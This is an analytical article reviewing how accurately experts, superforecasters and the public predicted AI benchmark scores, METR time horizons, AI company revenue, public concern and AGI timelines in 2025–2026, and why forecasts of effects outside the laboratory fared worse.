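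The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many forecasters doubted that a model could give someone with only basic training meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average penalty, by the formula above, is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the forecasters did worse here than on the benchmarks.

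Revenue was the biggest surprise. The median forecast put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) at $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Forecasters underestimated the companies' revenue partly because the survey used an old starting figure. It gave the total as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of the December total would have been about $22 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in the year, when many forecasters had expected it to double or triple.

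Forecasters overestimated public concern. In 2024, around 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was that this share would rise to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a small round number. They may also have expected the public to start worrying about AI because they think about it so much themselves.

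### The expert panel and METR's time horizons

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly asked AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters for forecasts since 2025. In November and December 2025, it asked what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best model would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

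This apparent five years of expected progress in a few weeks came from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one each but had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but each problem moved the score by almost seven percentage points, which can make an error look larger than it is.

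In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

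Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is almost exactly METR's long-run rate from 2019 to early 2025. If the experts had used the faster recent rate of doubling every four months, they would have forecast about 6.4 hours.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so most of the growth the experts expected by December had already happened.

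METR's November results make the experts' forecast of a 3.4-hour horizon at 80% success look too low. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon at 50% success. If METR's original five-to-one ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon is about five and a half hours. The forecast would be right only if the ratio were about eight to one.

This comparison is imperfect, however, because the tasks have changed. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The panel was forecasting results on that set. When METR added the Mythos preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks. The November results come from a newer set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. If the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same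 length, the experts' error is larger than it appears.

Small differences between horizons mean little. With the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon for the Mythos preview could be from about 1.3 to 7 hours.

The panel also forecast when a model would reach a horizon of eight hours at 80% success. The median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Starting from five and a half hours in November 2026, the horizon would pass eight hours by spring 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months.

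The 2026 forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, show how hard it is to choose the right trend. On 14 January 2026, the best horizon at 50% success was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. Recent growth looked faster, so Cotra set a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40. In early March, after Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

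So far the January forecast looks better than the correction. METR's estimate of 27 hours is close to the forecast's 24 and far below the correction's 100, though it may again miss some progress because of the harder tasks. In an informal poll in late 2025, about a dozen METR staff gave, on average, a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32.

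### Which questions people get wrong

Benchmark records may beat forecasts because only one team has to succeed. If 20 teams each have an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A forecaster who pictures a typical team, rather than the luckiest or cleverest one, will usually underestimate the best score.

Forecasts of carbon dioxide removal and public concern were both too high. Removing carbon dioxide from the air requires companies to build many large machines, which one clever team can't do alone. Public concern rises only when many people change their minds.

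AI revenue seems to break this pattern because it depends on customers, but Ramp's payment records showed that a small share of firms accounts for most business spending on AI. AI companies' revenue can therefore multiply while the typical firm barely changes what it does and most Americans still name other problems as the country's worst. So a forecaster could underestimate revenue and overestimate public concern in the same year.

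Forecasters in the 2025 survey did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory than on questions about benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because they had less data on those effects. Benchmarks have clear rules and frequent results, but there were few comparable records of AI's effects outside the laboratory at the time.

### Have forecasters improved?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been more accurate since 2022, but some of the later questions were easier to forecast. The clearest example is MATH. The best model's odds of solving a problem (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) rose about 14-fold from 2021 to June 2022, but only 2.3-fold over the next year. Hypermind's first forecast implied that the odds would double. Someone who predicted a doubling every year would have put the odds too low by a factor of seven in 2022, then forecast 67%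 for 2023, when the result was 69.6%. That person would have seemed to become a much better forecaster while using the same method.

The 2025 survey was also still open when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. About two thirds of the participants answered after the announcement. For them, forecasting a FrontierMath score of 40% in a year meant predicting a rise from 24%, which is much less daring than predicting a rise from 2%.

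The forecasters were also different. The superforecasters of 2022 were generalists, while the 2025 survey attracted AI enthusiasts who expected rapid progress. The expert panel has a broader membership than the 2025 survey, and its forecasts were too low for programming in late 2025 and probably for time horizons in 2026. These results suggest that forecasters as a whole have not caught up.

Steinhardt's record is better evidence of learning because it covers one person's judgments at two times. In 2021 he thought Hypermind's forecast for MATH was too optimistic, but the ranges he forecast a year later contained both results. He also listed most of the sources of improvement in advance, though he forgot that newer models would train on more text. However, he forecast only two numbers, and one of them was for the year when progress on MATH slowed.

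Researchers could separate skill from luck by asking the same people about the same kinds of benchmark every year and comparing their forecasts with those of a fixed rule, such as doubling the odds. The expert panel already has people it can question repeatedly. In spring 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters again answered a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale for comparing technologies. Experts raised their ratings by 0.2 points and superforecasters by 0.4, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

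### The disagreement over timelines

Forecasters disagree far more about the coming decades than about next year's scores. The expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. The definition requires an AI product that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their occupation, for at most five times the cost.

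The median of 2050 is conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating gives a year around 2057. A newspaper could quote either 2050 or 2057, and readers would have no reason to suspect that both came from the same survey.

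In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would equal the best AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in all fields by 2030. Earlier that year, he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or more. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil and Patel were forecasting different things, because automating all work could take years longer than matching every expert, especially if it requires robots.

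Better benchmark forecasts wouldn't necessarily settle the disagreement over when human-level AI will arrive, because two people can agree on next year's scores and still differ by decades on timing. According to Epoch AI, Erdil's past disagreement with people who expected AI sooner was largely about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than other respondents, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

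The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and those who expected human-level machines later scored as well as those who expected them sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading of the forecasters' accuracy would put the world roughly on track for their median date of 2030, but the same reasoning would also put it on track for the later dates.

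Mowshowitz and Naam differ in the same way over November's evidence from inside AI companies. Mowshowitz extended the rate of improvement in METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and wrote that a "naive extrapolation" puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. Naam used OpenAI's and Google's task records to measure how far agents still have to go, and concluded that the popular forecasts are badly misleading.

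Even a clear result in 2029 would be only weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance to AI surpassing every human expert before then, and another gives Erdil's 20%. If it happens, the first person will have given three times as much probability to the actual outcome as the second. If it doesn't, the second person will have given twice as much probability to the actual outcome (80% against 40%), and someone who had trusted the two equally would then favor the second by odds of two to one.

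In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the American economy, first with no assumption about AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. By comparing these forecasts, they found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from what they thought very capable AI would do to it, and less from how soon they expected such AI.

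The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Even in the rapid case, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, they expected the economy to grow by only about 3.5% a year. The median growth forecast without any assumption about AI was 2.5%.
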